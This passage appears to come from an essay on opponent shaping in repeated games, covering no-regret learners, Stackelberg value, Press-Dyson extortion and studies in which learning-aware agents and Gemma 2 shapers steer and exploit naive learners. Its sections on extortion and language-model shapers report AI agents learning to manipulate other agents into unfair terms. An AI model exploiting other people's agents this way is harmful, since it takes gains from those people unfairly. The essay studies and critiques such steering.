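The other case is a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis showed in *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) that a leader can still make a small profit in such a game. Their example is a penalty taker who knows how the goalkeeper learns from past kicks. Under suitable conditions, the kicker's total profit can grow with the square root of the number of kicks, even if the goalkeeper's records are inaccurate. With a hundred times as many kicks, the total profit would be about ten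 times as large, but the profit per kick would be only about a tenth as large. Because the profit per kick keeps shrinking, it doesn't make the goalkeeper's algorithm technically manipulable.

These guarantees are for two players. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), two learners each use Blum and Mansour's algorithm and try to match a third player, who wants the two of them to differ. Each learner has no swap regret, but the paper proves that together they are technically manipulable.

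### The buyer who learned to overpay

The best-known victim of this kind of steering is the buyer in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017). A seller offers this buyer one item in every round. The item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter, for an average of 0.5. A seller who charges a fixed price can earn at most 0.25 a round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

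Suppose instead that the seller gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges 1. The buyer uses a mean-based algorithm and keeps separate totals for each of the three values:

- When the item is worth 1, the price is never too high, so the buyer always takes it.
- When it is worth 0.5, the buyer gained 0.5 each time in the free half and now loses 0.5 each time. The total for buying stays above zero until the very end, so the buyer keeps paying twice what the item is worth.
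- When it is worth 0.25, the buyer gained 0.25 each time and now loses 0.75, so it gives up after 200 rounds of paying.

The seller earns 200 in those 200 rounds. In the remaining 400 it sells half the time and earns another 200. Its total is 400, a third more than it could earn with any fixed price. The seller can get the buyer to purchase in every round, yet end with almost no net gain, by offering more possible bids and timing the free and expensive periods for each. The seller's revenue then approaches 600, the full value of the goods to the buyer. The seller doesn't need to know how often each value comes up.

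A buyer who refuses to bid more than the item is worth gives up less. Against such a buyer, Braverman and colleagues' seller earns 350 by lowering its minimum price partway through. Braverman and colleagues also designed a safer algorithm, which ensures that the buyer has no regret about not playing as it would have if the item had been worth less. In the example, the buyer gains nothing overall from the 0.5 rounds, but would have come out ahead by stopping its purchases in them after round 800, as it does in the 0.25 rounds. The safer algorithm would detect this, and against it the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price.

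This is a Bayesian game, meaning that a player has private information, in this case what the item is worth. Ordinary swap regret isn't enough to protect a learner in such games. It isn't even clear what swap regret means, because a strategy is a plan that covers every value, and the same behaviour can come from different mixtures of plans. If a buyer takes the item half the time whether it is worth a lot or a little, the buyer might be alternating between "always buy" and "never buy", or between "buy only when it's worth a lot" and "buy only when it's worth a little". A rule that replaces "always buy" with something else would change the first mixture but not the second. Extensive-form games, in which players make several moves in sequence, as in poker, have the same problem.

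Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, solved this problem with a measure they call profile swap regret. Roughly, it is the learner's lowest regret across all the ways of breaking down the players' combined behaviour into such mixtures. They proved that a learner in these games is non-manipulable in the technical sense exactly when its profile swap regret per round shrinks to zero, and they gave an efficient algorithm that achieves this. Although a learner can keep its profile swap regret low, working out the value from the record of a game is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to calculate it.

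### The Stackelberg value as a moral line

One could use this definition to decide when steering is wrong. A leader would be acting fairly if it earned no more than its Stackelberg value, and manipulating the learner if it lastingly earned more. This test would be precise, and it would count the seller who lures a buyer with free goods as manipulative.

But it would also excuse some very harsh treatment. In chicken, a leader who commits to going straight gets 4 points, which is both its Stackelberg value and the highest payoff in the game, so nothing a leader does to a follower could count as manipulation. Philosophers who think pressure can be a form of manipulation would look at how the threat affects the follower's choices, which the definition ignores.

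Using the definition this way would also condemn steering that helps the learner. Suppose that in the game with Up and Down, the learner gets a bonus of 2 points whenever the leader plays Down, whatever the learner does. The bonus raises all three of the learner's totals equally, so its choices stay the same. A leader who can only commit must play Up in more than ten rounds out of eleven to be sure of earning its Stackelberg value of 0, and the learner then gets less than 0.2 points a round. If the leader instead plays Up for half the game and then Down, both are better off: the learner averages 1 point a round and the leader averages 0.9, far above its Stackelberg value.

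Something similar can happen with contracts. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024), someone who pays an agent according to results starts with a generous contract and later stops paying, and the agent reduces its effort only gradually. In one of the paper's examples, the agent ends up better off than under the best fixed contract. It would have got only that fixed contract with a low-swap-regret algorithm, even though the paper considers such an algorithm better.

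A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as a fixed strategy. Hartline's definition uses commitments to an action, or to probabilities for several actions, in a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, the best such commitment is to defect, and the Stackelberg value is 0. If a learner responds to tit-for-tat by cooperating, both players get 1 point a round. The tit-for-tat player then earns more than its Stackelberg value over the long run, so the learner is technically manipulable, though hardly anyone would say it was wronged.

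A no-regret learner could never reach that outcome. Cooperating earns it 1 point less than defecting against the same move, so its regret per round equals the share of rounds in which it cooperates. To keep its regret low, it must defect nearly all the time, even against tit-for-tat, and it ends up with about 0. The regret calculation holds the other player's moves fixed, even though they might have been different if the learner had played differently. A naive learner whose policy depends on the previous round can at least account for tit-for-tat's retaliation.

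We could avoid condemning tit-for-tat by letting the leader commit to a whole policy that reacts to what has happened so far. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, go further and treat the choice of a complete learning algorithm as a commitment to which the other player responds. Tit-for-tat then counts as ordinary leadership, but so does extortion, because an extortion policy is also a fixed way of reacting. Under this definition, the leader's Stackelberg value in the prisoner's dilemma rises to about 1.5 points a round, so an extorter could take nearly all the gains from cooperation without exceeding that value.

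So the line would rule out tit-for-tat on the narrow reading and allow extortion on the wide one. Most people would disagree with both results, and the mathematics doesn't determine which reading to use.

The definition also does not include intent. A shop might give away samples because it has too much stock and later charge high prices because its costs have risen. If its customers learn from totals, it could earn more than its Stackelberg value without planning to. Hartline makes the related point that a leader who deliberately commits to a high price looks exactly like a seller who doesn't know whether the price is a good one.

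The Stackelberg value is more useful as a measure of power. It is how much a leader can get just by being predictable, so any profit above that depends on the learner's particular way of learning. That extra profit is relevant to whether the leader is exploiting a weakness, but whether exploiting it is wrong depends on other things, such as what happens to the learner.

### Whose fault is it?

A defender of steering can say that, since safer algorithms exist, the blame for a learner's losses lies with whoever chose its algorithm. Blum and Mansour's construction has been available for two decades and works with any no-regret algorithm. On this view, a firm that still uses a mean-based learner has chosen to be exposed, and other players have no duty to protect it.

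In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite a proof that in some games, another algorithm would do at least as well as standard ones such as exponential weights against every strategic opponent, and better against some. In those games, choosing the standard algorithm therefore has no advantage against such opponents.

In other games, however, players can earn less by using a safer algorithm. In the experiments in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026), players who switched from a no-regret to a no-swap-regret algorithm usually earned less, while their opponents usually earned more. This may be partly because the safer algorithms learn more slowly, since raising their learning rate gave promising results. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) proves that in some games, a player facing a no-swap-regret learner does at least as well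 with an ordinary no-regret algorithm as with a no-swap-regret one, and sometimes better.

The safer algorithm, no-swap-regret learning, can also make a learner easier to lead. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that a leader can get close to its Stackelberg value against any no-swap-regret learner in a moderate number of rounds. Against one particular mean-based learner, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions. No-swap-regret learning therefore protects the learner only by preventing the leader from gaining more than its Stackelberg value. If the Stackelberg outcome is harsh for the learner, that outcome may arrive sooner.

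Low swap regret also takes time to achieve. In Hartline's review, the best guarantee for swap regret with *k* actions takes *k* times as many rounds to reach a given level as the guarantee for ordinary regret. A learner choosing among 100 prices might need 100 times as long. In the meantime, even a small amount of regret can be worth a lot to a leader, as another of Hartline's examples shows:

| | Left | Right |
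|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The leader wants the learner to play Left, but the learner slightly prefers Right whenever the leader plays Up, so the Stackelberg value is 0. If the leader always plays Up and the learner still plays Left half the time, the learner's regret is only 0.005 a round, but the leader earns 0.5. An algorithm tuned for payoffs of up to 1 is guaranteed to bring its swap regret down to 0.005 only after about 220,000 rounds, though it may well get there sooner. A guarantee that the leader's extra profit will eventually vanish is of little use to a learner whose game ends before then.

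The strongest protection may not be achievable for more complicated problems, because keeping full swap regret low is intractable in general online learning, according to *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026). Efficient algorithms can keep the weaker profile swap regret low, which is enough to stop a leader from getting more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. But the paper that introduced profile swap regret appeared only in 2025, so it would be unfair to blame anyone for not having used it earlier.

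Not knowing the seller's schedule is no reason for a buyer to go without a no-swap-regret algorithm, because the algorithm works from the buyer's own payoffs. Braverman and colleagues do point out that the buyer's behaviour looks foolish only to someone who has seen the schedule. The buyer can't tell whether a run of high prices is permanent or a passing anomaly, and search engines generally don't publish how they set the minimum prices in their advertising auctions.

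Not knowing about the danger is a better excuse. Most standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, so someone who picks one will probably be exposed without realising it. The risk also depends on what the leader knows. To plan the schedule of Up and then Down, the leader has to know the learner's payoffs, and Zhang and colleagues showed that a leader who doesn't know them can't reliably reach even its Stackelberg value. Someone whose payoffs were private when they chose an algorithm may therefore become vulnerable later if another party works them out. A good algorithm also doesn't make up for a lack of information. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found that a player who starts out knowing less can remain at a disadvantage however long the game lasts.

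The argument from fault is therefore fairly strong when a large advertiser with its own engineers loses money to an auctioneer, and weak when a shopper loses money through an agent that somebody else built. Even in the advertiser's case, it mostly concerns who should bear the loss. A homeowner who leaves the door unlocked may get less sympathy from the insurer, but that doesn't excuse the burglar. Defenders of steering would reply that a burglar takes what belongs to someone else, whereas the learner never had a right to the money it failed to earn. The two sides disagree about whether the learner had that right, and the existence of a safer algorithm can't settle the question.

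The argument also assumes that the learner bears the loss. When the learner is a shop's pricing algorithm, the loss may instead fall on customers, who had no part in choosing the algorithm. Hartline discusses a proposal for regulators to audit pricing algorithms by estimating their regret from sales data. Mean-based algorithms would pass an audit for ordinary regret, and a rival could then steer them towards prices that are worse for consumers. Hartline therefore favours auditing for swap regret, which would also fail algorithms that keep prices high by playing tit-for-tat.

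## What happens to the learners who are shaped

Some steered learners end up with almost nothing, while others do far better than they would have unsteered. The outcome depends largely on the game and on the partners the shaper trained with. The baseline matters too, because a learner can do better than under mutual defection but worse than under mutual cooperation, as happens with extortion.

### Extortion in numbers

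In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player in a long prisoner's dilemma can fix the ratio between the two players' rewards, whatever the other player does. That player only needs to remember the previous round. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) quotes their description of this as "a unilateral claim to an unfair share of rewards". *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes such strategies as allowing "the manipulation and extortion of opponents".

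Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2, as in the prisoner's dilemma used so far. An extorter who wants three times as much as its victim can follow this rule, which comes from a formula given by Meulemans and colleagues:

- If the other player cooperated in the last round, cooperate with probability 5/7.
- If the other player defected in the last round, defect.

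This is tit-for-tat, except that the extorter fails to return two favours in every seven. If the victim cooperates in a fraction *f* of the rounds, the extorter cooperates in 5/7 of that fraction. Their average rewards over a long game are:

extorter: 2f − (5/7)f = (9/7)f

victim: 2 × (5/7)f − f = (3/7)f

The extorter gets three times as much as the victim at every value of *f*. The victim does best by cooperating in every round, which gives it about 0.43 a round and the extorter about 1.29. That is more than the 0 the victim would get under mutual defection, but less than the 1 it would get under mutual cooperation.

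A naive learner is an ideal victim for an extorter because cooperating more raises its own reward, so its updates keep moving it in that direction. If it cooperates in a further 10% of the rounds, it gains about 0.04 and the extorter gains about 0.13. Press and Dyson called a player that adapts in this way "evolutionary", and *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) notes that extortion is perfectly suited to such an opponent.

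An extorter can choose a different factor. If the victim always cooperates, the results are:

| Extorter's factor | Chance of returning a favour | Extorter gets | Victim gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 71% | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 57% | 1.43 | 0.14 |

As the factor grows, the extorter's reward approaches 1.5, but the victim has less reason to cooperate, so a harsh extorter may have to wait longer for a learner to give in.

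Other opponents are harder to extort. When an extorter plays against tit-for-tat, both eventually defect in the same round, and after that neither cooperates again. An opponent who understands the extorter's rule can also refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. Refusing lowers its own payoff by 0.43 a round and the extorter's by 1.29. A naive learner can't bargain like this because it treats the extorter's policy as fixed. People can also be vulnerable to extortion, according to the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*.

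Extorters also need someone to extort. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) models populations in which more successful strategies spread. Extorters can invade a population of unconditional cooperators but can't take it over, because two extorters earn nothing from each other. With an extortion factor of 3, the population settles at two extorters for every three cooperators.

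### When extorters meet

Press and Dyson derived their extorters mathematically. Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents, which maximise their reward over a co-player's whole course of learning, learn similar policies on their own. In the simplest version of the experiment, each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Even agents that began by always defecting learned to extort naive learners. The Press-Dyson formula fitted the policies from 64 runs far better than it fitted random policies.

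Over a long game, a Press-Dyson extorter never leaves its victim worse off than mutual defection would, because the victim's gain over mutual defection, (3/7)f, can't be negative. Shapers with longer memories, such as those that turn on a cooperative learner towards the end of a series, aren't bound by this limit.

Two extorters with a factor of 3 soon stop cooperating and get 0 each. If one always cooperated instead, it would get 0.43. Each extorter therefore has the same reason as a naive learner to cooperate more. When Meulemans and colleagues took agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other, both became cooperative.

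The researchers also paired agents that learned by their own method, COALA-PG, with agents that learned by the M-FOS rule. The M-FOS agents had defected without such partners, but with them they learned to cooperate. The steered M-FOS agents gained as much as the COALA-PG agents that shaped them, averaging 0.853 points a round compared with 0.850.

Meulemans and colleagues also tested whether LOLA agents that simulate many of a co-player's updates learn extortion or simply defect. They trained an agent with 20 simulated updates, froze its policy, and then trained a new naive learner against it. The learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, so the LOLA agent had learned extortion. Pairs of these LOLA agents did better when the researchers added an ordinary learning term, based on the co-player's current policy instead of a simulated one.

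### Cooperation that depends on naive learners

Meulemans and colleagues then trained agents in groups. Learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection when grouped only with each other, but they cooperated fully with each other when the group also included naive learners.

The explanation combines the two earlier results. Playing against naive learners teaches an agent that its behaviour can change what others do, so it moves from defection towards extortion. Playing against other learning-aware agents then moves it from extortion towards cooperation. Without naive learners, an agent never observes anyone learning, so it cannot discover that reciprocating now would bring more cooperation later.

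The pattern also appeared in agents with neural networks and long memories. These agents met naive learners in three quarters of their training games, without being told which kind of partner they faced. They cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners. When the researchers removed the naive learners from training, the agents no longer cooperated with each other. These results come from five runs of each method, with games of only 10 rounds.

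The learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other by practising on naive learners they could exploit. This harmed nobody in the experiments, because the naive learners were only training partners whose parameters the researchers threw away. If learning-aware agents instead learned in a real market, where the naive learners were other people's buying agents, the exploitation would harm those people.

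### Sharing the cleaning

A learner can do more than its share of the work and still benefit from being steered. Meulemans and colleagues found this in CleanUp-lite, a small two-player game with an orchard on one side of a grid and a river on the other. Each apple an agent picks is worth 1 point. Dirt keeps appearing in the river, and apples grow more slowly as it builds up. With one dirty patch, a new apple appears with probability 2/3 at each step, and with three patches none appear. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent would rather pick apples while the other cleans. An agent can "zap" the other, which freezes it for five steps.

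Each naive learner played 100 games of 64 steps against a shaper and updated its policy after every batch. Shapers trained with COALA-PG steered the naive learners into zapping less and cleaning considerably more than the shapers did. As a result, the river was cleaner and more apples grew. The naive learners also earned more on average than those that faced agents trained by other methods.

This comparison's baseline is a naive learner with a different sophisticated partner. The study doesn't report how two naive learners would have done together, so it remains uncertain whether having a shaper at all benefits them. The naive learners also earned less than they could have with a partner that shared the cleaning equally and kept the river just as clean. When Meulemans and colleagues added other COALA-PG agents to the training, the shapers shared the cleaning more fairly with each other and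 zapped each other less often than they had zapped naive learners.

### Learners that adapt in context

Weis and colleagues found that agents can go from extortion to cooperation without being split into naive and learning-aware groups. Their agents adapted in context during each game, which made them open to steering, and updated their parameters between games, which let them learn to steer others. Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed policy, without being told which. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other in ten runs with each of two learning methods.

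To find out why, the researchers took two agents that had each learned to extort a frozen in-context learner and trained them against each other. Within a game, each agent's attempts at extortion led the other to cooperate more, and the updates between games reinforced this cooperation.

They also changed the training in two ways, and both changes led to mutual defection:

- **No fixed opponents.** Each agent trained only against another learning agent. It no longer met a range of opponents, so it had no reason to learn to adapt during a game.
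- **Labelled opponents.** Each agent learned at the start of a game what kind of opponent it had, and the exact policy if the opponent was a fixed one. It no longer had to work this out from the other's moves.

Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation emerged because the agents had to infer who they were facing and adapt, which also left them open to extortion. The second change could also have let agents use a separate policy when they knew they were facing another learner, so that what they learned from fixed opponents no longer affected how they treated fellow learners. Under either explanation, the agents that cooperated were the ones that couldn't tell learners and fixed opponents apart in advance.

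These experiments complicate the advice to protect an agent by making it impossible to steer. A learner that never adapted to its partner would be safe from extortion, but the agents here escaped mutual defection by adapting to each other. A fixed tit-for-tat policy avoids this trade-off in a simple prisoner's dilemma, but only because its designer already knows what a good policy looks like.

### Language models in five games

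The largest losses to a steered agent come from the language-model study by Garcia Segura and colleagues. In the baseline, two copies of Gemma 2 played each other as naive learners, updating after every 20-round episode. In the shaping runs, one copy updated only after five episodes. It aimed to maximise its total reward across them, and saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. After training, each pair played 100 games. The average rewards per round were:

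| Game | Each player without a shaper | Shaper | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The prisoner's dilemma uses a different scale, on which each player gets 1 for mutual defection. The target ended up with 0.1. The researchers point out that no extorter of the Press-Dyson kind could have done as well as this shaper. If a player gets 4 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for cooperating with a defector, which fits the results, even the harshest extorter would average less than 3.67 and leave its victim with more than 1. An extorted player is responding as well as it can to an unfavorable strategy, but this target was making a mistake, because it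 could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting.

The shaper reached this outcome in three stages. It sharply reduced its cooperation early in training, then held it at a level that kept the target cooperating, and finally lowered it again until it was defecting almost all the time. The two players' combined reward still doubled, from 2 to about 4.06, so anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that shaping had helped.

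In matching pennies, both players choose heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average, whatever the other does, but the target lost nearly every round because the shaper had learned to predict its choices.

In Chicken, the baseline of 2 is misleading because no pair shared the points equally. In each of ten runs without a shaper, one player ended up going straight and got 3, while the other swerved and got 1. Each player won half of these runs, but the shaper won all of its runs. Its target therefore got 1, which is a point below the average but the same as it got in the runs it lost without a shaper.

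In the stag hunt, nine runs out of ten without a shaper ended with both players hunting hares, the worse of the two equilibria. With a shaper, both players hunted stags in every run and earned about three times as much. A selfish shaper had no reason to exploit its target, because its own reward was highest when they cooperated.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers added a bonus to the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation, which made it the shaper's best outcome. Both players then cooperated, and the target got 2.86 instead of 1. The shaper got 5.88, but that includes the bonus, so the two rewards aren't comparable. This shows that a shaper with cooperative goals can help a selfish learner, whereas the selfish shaper in the ordinary game harmed its target. Making the shaper care about the total reward doesn't necessarily lead to mutual cooperation. When the researchers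 tried this, the shaper cooperated and the other player defected at equilibrium.

The target's starting point made little difference. Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the three competitive games with targets that initially chose the first action (cooperating, in the prisoner's dilemma) about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, these targets ended up with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07, respectively. The shaper stopped cooperating sooner against the more cooperative targets. A learner that starts out less cooperative is therefore only slightly harder to exploit.

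The shaper's extra information doesn't explain the results. When the researchers gave one of two naive learners a summary of the current episode, that learner didn't gain a similar advantage. It still had no incentive to consider how its partner would play after the next update.

Most of the shaping results come from five runs each, but the differences are so large compared with the variation between runs that chance is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear how far the findings extend, because the study used a single model with about two billion parameters and every game offered each player two moves. Players chose a move by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D", so they couldn't negotiate, make promises or accuse each other of cheating. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be harder to shape or better at shaping others. The rewards cover only play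 after training, so they don't include what the target earned or lost during it.

### Shapers that train with each other

In all of these experiments except those with mixed groups, the shaper learned to exploit its partner whenever the game rewarded that. Shapers trained with each other can behave quite differently. Duque and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train agents against copies of themselves, then entered them in a Coin Game tournament. Ten trained versions of each method played ten of every other method. The opponents included LOQA and M-FOS agents, and agents that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random.

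The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other, and agents that always defected could not exploit them. They also cooperated with agents that always cooperated, although they could have taken those agents' coins without risking retaliation. But none of the agents learned during the tournament, so the results don't show how shapers would treat a learner they could change.

The researchers ran a second tournament with a bargaining game. Two agents each ask for between 0 and 5 of an item, and each gets this reward:

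(the agent's request × the item's value to it) / (the larger of 5 and the two requests added together)

Suppose two agents each value half of the items at 5 and the other half at 1, and the items one agent values at 5 are those the other values at 1. If both ask for 5 of every item, each averages 1.5 per item. If both ask for 5 of the items they value more and 1 of the rest, each averages about 2.17. But if only one agent limits its requests this way and the other asks for 5 of everything, the one that asks for everything averages about 2.33 and the other about 1.33. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent chooses how much to ask for.

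Ordinary learners asked for everything. Agents trained to maximise the sum of both rewards did well together but never learned to retaliate, so ordinary learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted agents that always asked for everything. Training was unstable, so the researchers used the best version of each agent from training rather than the final one.

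Advantage Alignment also did well in Commons Harvest Open, where seven agents pick apples from six bushes. Apples grow back only if others remain nearby, so greedy picking destroys a bush permanently. In the tests, five copies of the trained agent played with two greedy agents. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a purpose-built exploiter scores 1, the Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63 and the next best method averaged 0.94.

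That score counts only what the five copies earned. The agents with the best score were less generous to others than it might suggest, since they guarded their bushes and zapped anyone who came close. When Duque and colleagues doubled the weight of the shaping term, most runs produced agents that moved between bushes and left some apples on each. That policy was better for the group as a whole but scored lower in the tests. The 1.63 figure also comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

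*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* simulates a century in which five companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk and three investors decide which companies to fund. Each company bears the cost of its own climate spending, but all of them benefit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended up with more total wealth than ordinary learners. They spent less on climate protection but brought the final risk down to the same level, because they spent when the risk was rising. They also spread their investments more evenly across the companies.

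With the simulation's original settings, even strong incentives to invest responsibly hardly affected the outcome. The researchers therefore multiplied the effectiveness of climate spending by 70 to create a social dilemma, in which what was good for each company conflicted with what was good for all. The advantage of shaping depends on this change, so we can infer little from it about real climate investment.

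Every company and every investor in the main comparison was a shaper, so there was no naive learner to exploit. The results show what a group gains when all its members use the same method, but not how a company that learned in the ordinary way would fare among shapers.

Part of the cooperation may come from a bias early in training rather than from steering. Once an agent can predict its rewards accurately, the sum of past advantages in the shaping term should average zero. Early in training, however, the agent's play improves faster than its predictions, so its rewards keep exceeding what it predicted and the sum is positive. The formula then favours moves that help others, much as if the agent were working for everyone's benefit. According to the researchers, this bias fades later in training, but by then it has kept the agents from settling into defection.

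### More than two players

With several players, a shaper can improve the total result while leaving some of the others to do the work. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested this in four games with three to five players. Groups with a shaper generally earned higher total rewards than groups of naive learners, though the advantage shrank with more players. The shapers either earned about as much as the naive learners or exploited them heavily. In every three-player game, a single shaper exploited the other two.

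The researchers' version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how the total and the individual results can come apart. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives every other player 2. Suppose that a shaper in a group of three always defects. Measured from a baseline of 0 for mutual defection, the results are:

| Naive learners who cooperate | Shaper gets | Each cooperator gets | Other naive learner gets | Total |
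|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 1 | – | 6 |

If one learner cooperates, the group gains 3 points but the cooperator loses 1. If both learners cooperate, the shaper still exploits them, but each learner is better off than under mutual defection. They would do even better if the shaper also cooperated, since each player would then get 3 points.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Souly and colleagues found that the total reward was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. It fell when shapers became the majority, because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. Suppose that in a group of five, all the shapers defect and all the naive learners cooperate. Going from one shaper to four reduces the total reward from 28 to 7, and the reward for each naive learner from 5 to −1.

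In a game called Snowdrift, by contrast, adding shapers raised the total. Snow blocks a road, and everyone benefits if at least one player clears it. The players who shovel split the work among themselves, so each would rather leave it to someone else. With more shapers, the group settled more easily on which naive learner would shovel.

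## Whether good outcomes justify the steering

People who defend shaping by its results would point to the cleared road in Snowdrift, whichever player had to shovel. Meulemans and colleagues note that in earlier studies, adding one learning-aware agent to a group of naive learners often improved the outcome for everyone. A defence based on such findings goes like this:

1. Learners that nobody steers end up in mutual defection.
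2. Shaping leaves both players better off.
3. An influence that benefits its target does not wrong it.
4. Therefore, shaping is fair.

### Do learners need steering?

Naive learners, including those built on language models, usually end up defecting against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though some don't, such as Q-learners that start with optimistic estimates. Many other games have no mutual defection to escape. In matching pennies, for example, the target loses whatever the shaper wins.

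Even learners that need steering may not need much. Tit-for-tat gives a naive learner enough reason to cooperate, and it shares the gains equally. If steering is justified because it rescues learners from mutual defection, only as much steering as the rescue requires is justified. The extorter didn't need the extra share as an incentive, because it would also have gained from cooperating on equal terms.

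### Better off than what?

With an extortion factor of 3, the victim earns 0.43 points a round, more than under mutual defection but less than under equal cooperation. So we have to choose a baseline before we can say whether shaping left a learner better off.

The defence compares the learner's outcome with what would have happened without the steering. The learner's starting point is a poor baseline because learners also change by themselves. Carroll and colleagues make this point about people, who change even when nobody manipulates them, often for the better. Two learners that start out choosing at random average 0.5 points a round, so an extorted learner on 0.43 has lost a little compared with the start. But two naive learners would probably have drifted down towards 0, and compared with that, the extorted learner has gained. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate such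 "natural shifts" for recommender systems by approximating how people's preferences would have changed without a recommender.

In a two-player game, we also have to decide who would have taken the shaper's place. The learner might have met another naive learner and got 0, met a tit-for-tat player and got 1, or had no partner.

By this baseline, the same shaper can harm one learner and benefit another. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's article on M-FOS, naive learners scored less against M-FOS than they would have under mutual defection, because they couldn't update fast enough to keep up with its policy changes. The researchers then tried a learner that could see the shaper's next policy and work out a nearly optimal response. Against this learner, M-FOS turned to extortion and averaged 1.29 points a round on the scale used here. If the learner always cooperated, it got about 0.43,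 so the ability to respond quickly turned a loss into a gain.

However, beating a bad alternative may not be enough to justify the steering. Suppose a boat owner demands a drowning swimmer's life savings for a rescue. The swimmer is better off accepting, but most people would say that the boat owner took advantage. The extorter is harder to defend than the boat owner, because it helps cause the bad alternative, mutual defection, while the boat owner didn't put the swimmer in the water.

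A second possible baseline is what the players would have got under a fair agreement. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda on how AI systems can work with each other and with people, mentions several rules for fair division, including choosing the outcome with the largest product of the parties' rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, equal cooperation gives a product of 1 × 1 = 1, while the extorter's terms give 1.29 × 0.43, or about 0.55.

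Fairness rules can lead to different splits when the players' positions differ. In the bargain over a shared job, the follower could earn 0.2 elsewhere and the leader nothing. Maximizing the product of the players' rewards gives each of them half a point. If we count only what each player gains over having no deal, the follower should get 0.6. The Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution to the group, produces the same split. A leader who keeps the point in 75% of rounds leaves the follower with 0.25, which is unfair by all of these rules, even though it is more than the 0.2 the follower could earn elsewhere.

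Defenders of steering can reply that the leader never owed the follower 0.6 points, and that offering someone a poor deal doesn't harm them. They seem right about harm, but people who object to extortion usually mean that it is unfair, and comparing the outcome with the no-steering baseline can't show whether the deal is fair.

A third option is to judge the result by the learner's own standard of success. This avoids imposing an outsider's idea of fairness, but the verdict then depends on what that standard is. An extorted learner that always cooperates is responding as well as it can to the extorter's policy, so it has succeeded if that is its goal. It has still failed by a no-regret learner's standard, because defecting against the same moves from the extorter would have earned more.

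A learner that only maximises its reward will also accept terms that the person it represents might have rejected. The Cooperative AI Foundation's article reports that some people respond to extortion by "disciplining" the extorter, lowering their own payoff in order to lower the extorter's too. They may be hoping for better terms later, or simply refusing to accept an unfair share. The researchers didn't see this behaviour in any of the artificial agents they trained with M-FOS, except possibly in M-FOS agents playing each other.

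The three baselines give different verdicts on the learners in earlier examples:

| Steered learner | Compared with no steering | Compared with a fair agreement | By the standard of responding as well as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extorted learner in the prisoner's dilemma | Gains | Loses | Succeeds |
| Language model exploited in the prisoner's dilemma | Loses | Loses | Fails |
| Language model that gives way in chicken | Loses on average | Loses | Succeeds |
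| Language model led to hunt stags | Usually gains | Gets its fair share | Succeeds |

Only the stag hunt supports the defence on all three counts. Therefore, only some shapers leave both players better off, and even when they do, the terms can be unfair.

### Can help still be a wrong?

The defence also assumes that an influence can't wrong someone it benefits. Few philosophers, if any, defend that assumption about manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if manipulation were wrong only because it harms the target, then manipulating people for their own good would never be wrong in any respect. Most people find that implausible. Critics of nudges, which are subtle changes to how people encounter a choice, do not withdraw the charge of manipulation just because a nudge helps.

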